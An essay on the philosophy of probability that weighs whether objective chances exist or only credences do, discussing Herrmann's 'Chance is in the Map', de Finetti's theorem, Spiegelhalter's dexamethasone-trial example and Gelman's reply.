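People in this debate often confuse the claim that statistical reasoning doesn't need chances with the claim that there are none. The title of Herrmann and colleagues' essay, *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, sounds like the second claim, since the map is a person's picture of the world and the territory is the world itself. But they say they are defending only the first, although they lean towards the second.

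A commenter with the username TAG objected that a probability could be in both the map and the territory. People clearly have credences, so the question is whether chances exist too, and evidence that people have credences can't settle it. TAG also doubted that simplicity could help, because whether chance or deterministic laws look like the extra assumption depends on whether someone starts by assuming determinism or randomness.

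Herrmann agreed that de Finetti's theorem doesn't rule out chances. He added that some versions of quantum theory treat chance as fundamental, so anyone who thinks those theories might be true shouldn't rule it out either. But he took the theorem as strong evidence against treating chance as real in cases such as a card lying face down on a table. His conclusion about the card is plausible, but a better reason for it is that whether the card is an ace is already fixed.

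In a 2024 essay for Nature, reprinted in Scientific American, Spiegelhalter says that we perhaps don't have to decide whether chances exist in the everyday world, because de Finetti showed that we can act as if they do. Yet he concludes that probability "probably does not exist" in that world.

Spiegelhalter's example of a medical trial supports the first claim. More than 6,000 patients in hospital with COVID-19 received standard care, either with or without the steroid dexamethasone. The analysis assumed that everyone in the same group had the same probability of surviving for 28 days. Spiegelhalter considers this assumption false, but the steroid's benefit for patients on ventilators was so clear that a more realistic model would hardly have changed the conclusion. Statisticians can therefore save lives using probabilities that aren't any patient's true chance of survival. But this doesn't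 show that the patients had no true chances. Spiegelhalter says that the underlying probability differs from patient to patient, and someone who believes in objective chances could take this literally. He could reply that he means only that a doctor who knew more about the patients would give them different probabilities.

Spiegelhalter supports the second claim mainly by pointing to failed attempts to define objective probability. Endless repetitions of a trial are unrealistic, and nobody can verify a propensity to have a heart attack. These failures give some reason for doubt, but people measured temperature successfully long before they had a good account of what it was. He also makes exceptions for roulette wheels, shuffled cards, gases and genetic inheritance, where he thinks it may be reasonable to speak of "the" probability.

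Costa objects that Spiegelhalter revives the old confusion about de Finetti's slogan by talking of acting "as if" probability existed. People really have credences, so they don't need to pretend.

Andrew Gelman disagrees with Spiegelhalter for another reason. In his blog post *Why probability probably doesn’t exist* (2025), he says that probability fails to exist only in the way that straight lines and real numbers fail to exist. All three belong to mathematical models, and he sees no reason to single out probability. One of his readers replied that a triangle drawn on the ground is the same before and after someone measures it, while the probability that a baseball team won yesterday's game changes from 0.54 to 1 when someone learns the result. The reply is fair for credences, but a believer in chance would say that the chance changed during the game, whether or not anyone was watching.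 Gelman's comparison doesn't settle this dispute. The edge of a table is nearly straight whatever anyone thinks, and the two sides disagree about whether a coin has a similarly independent property that corresponds to a probability of one half.
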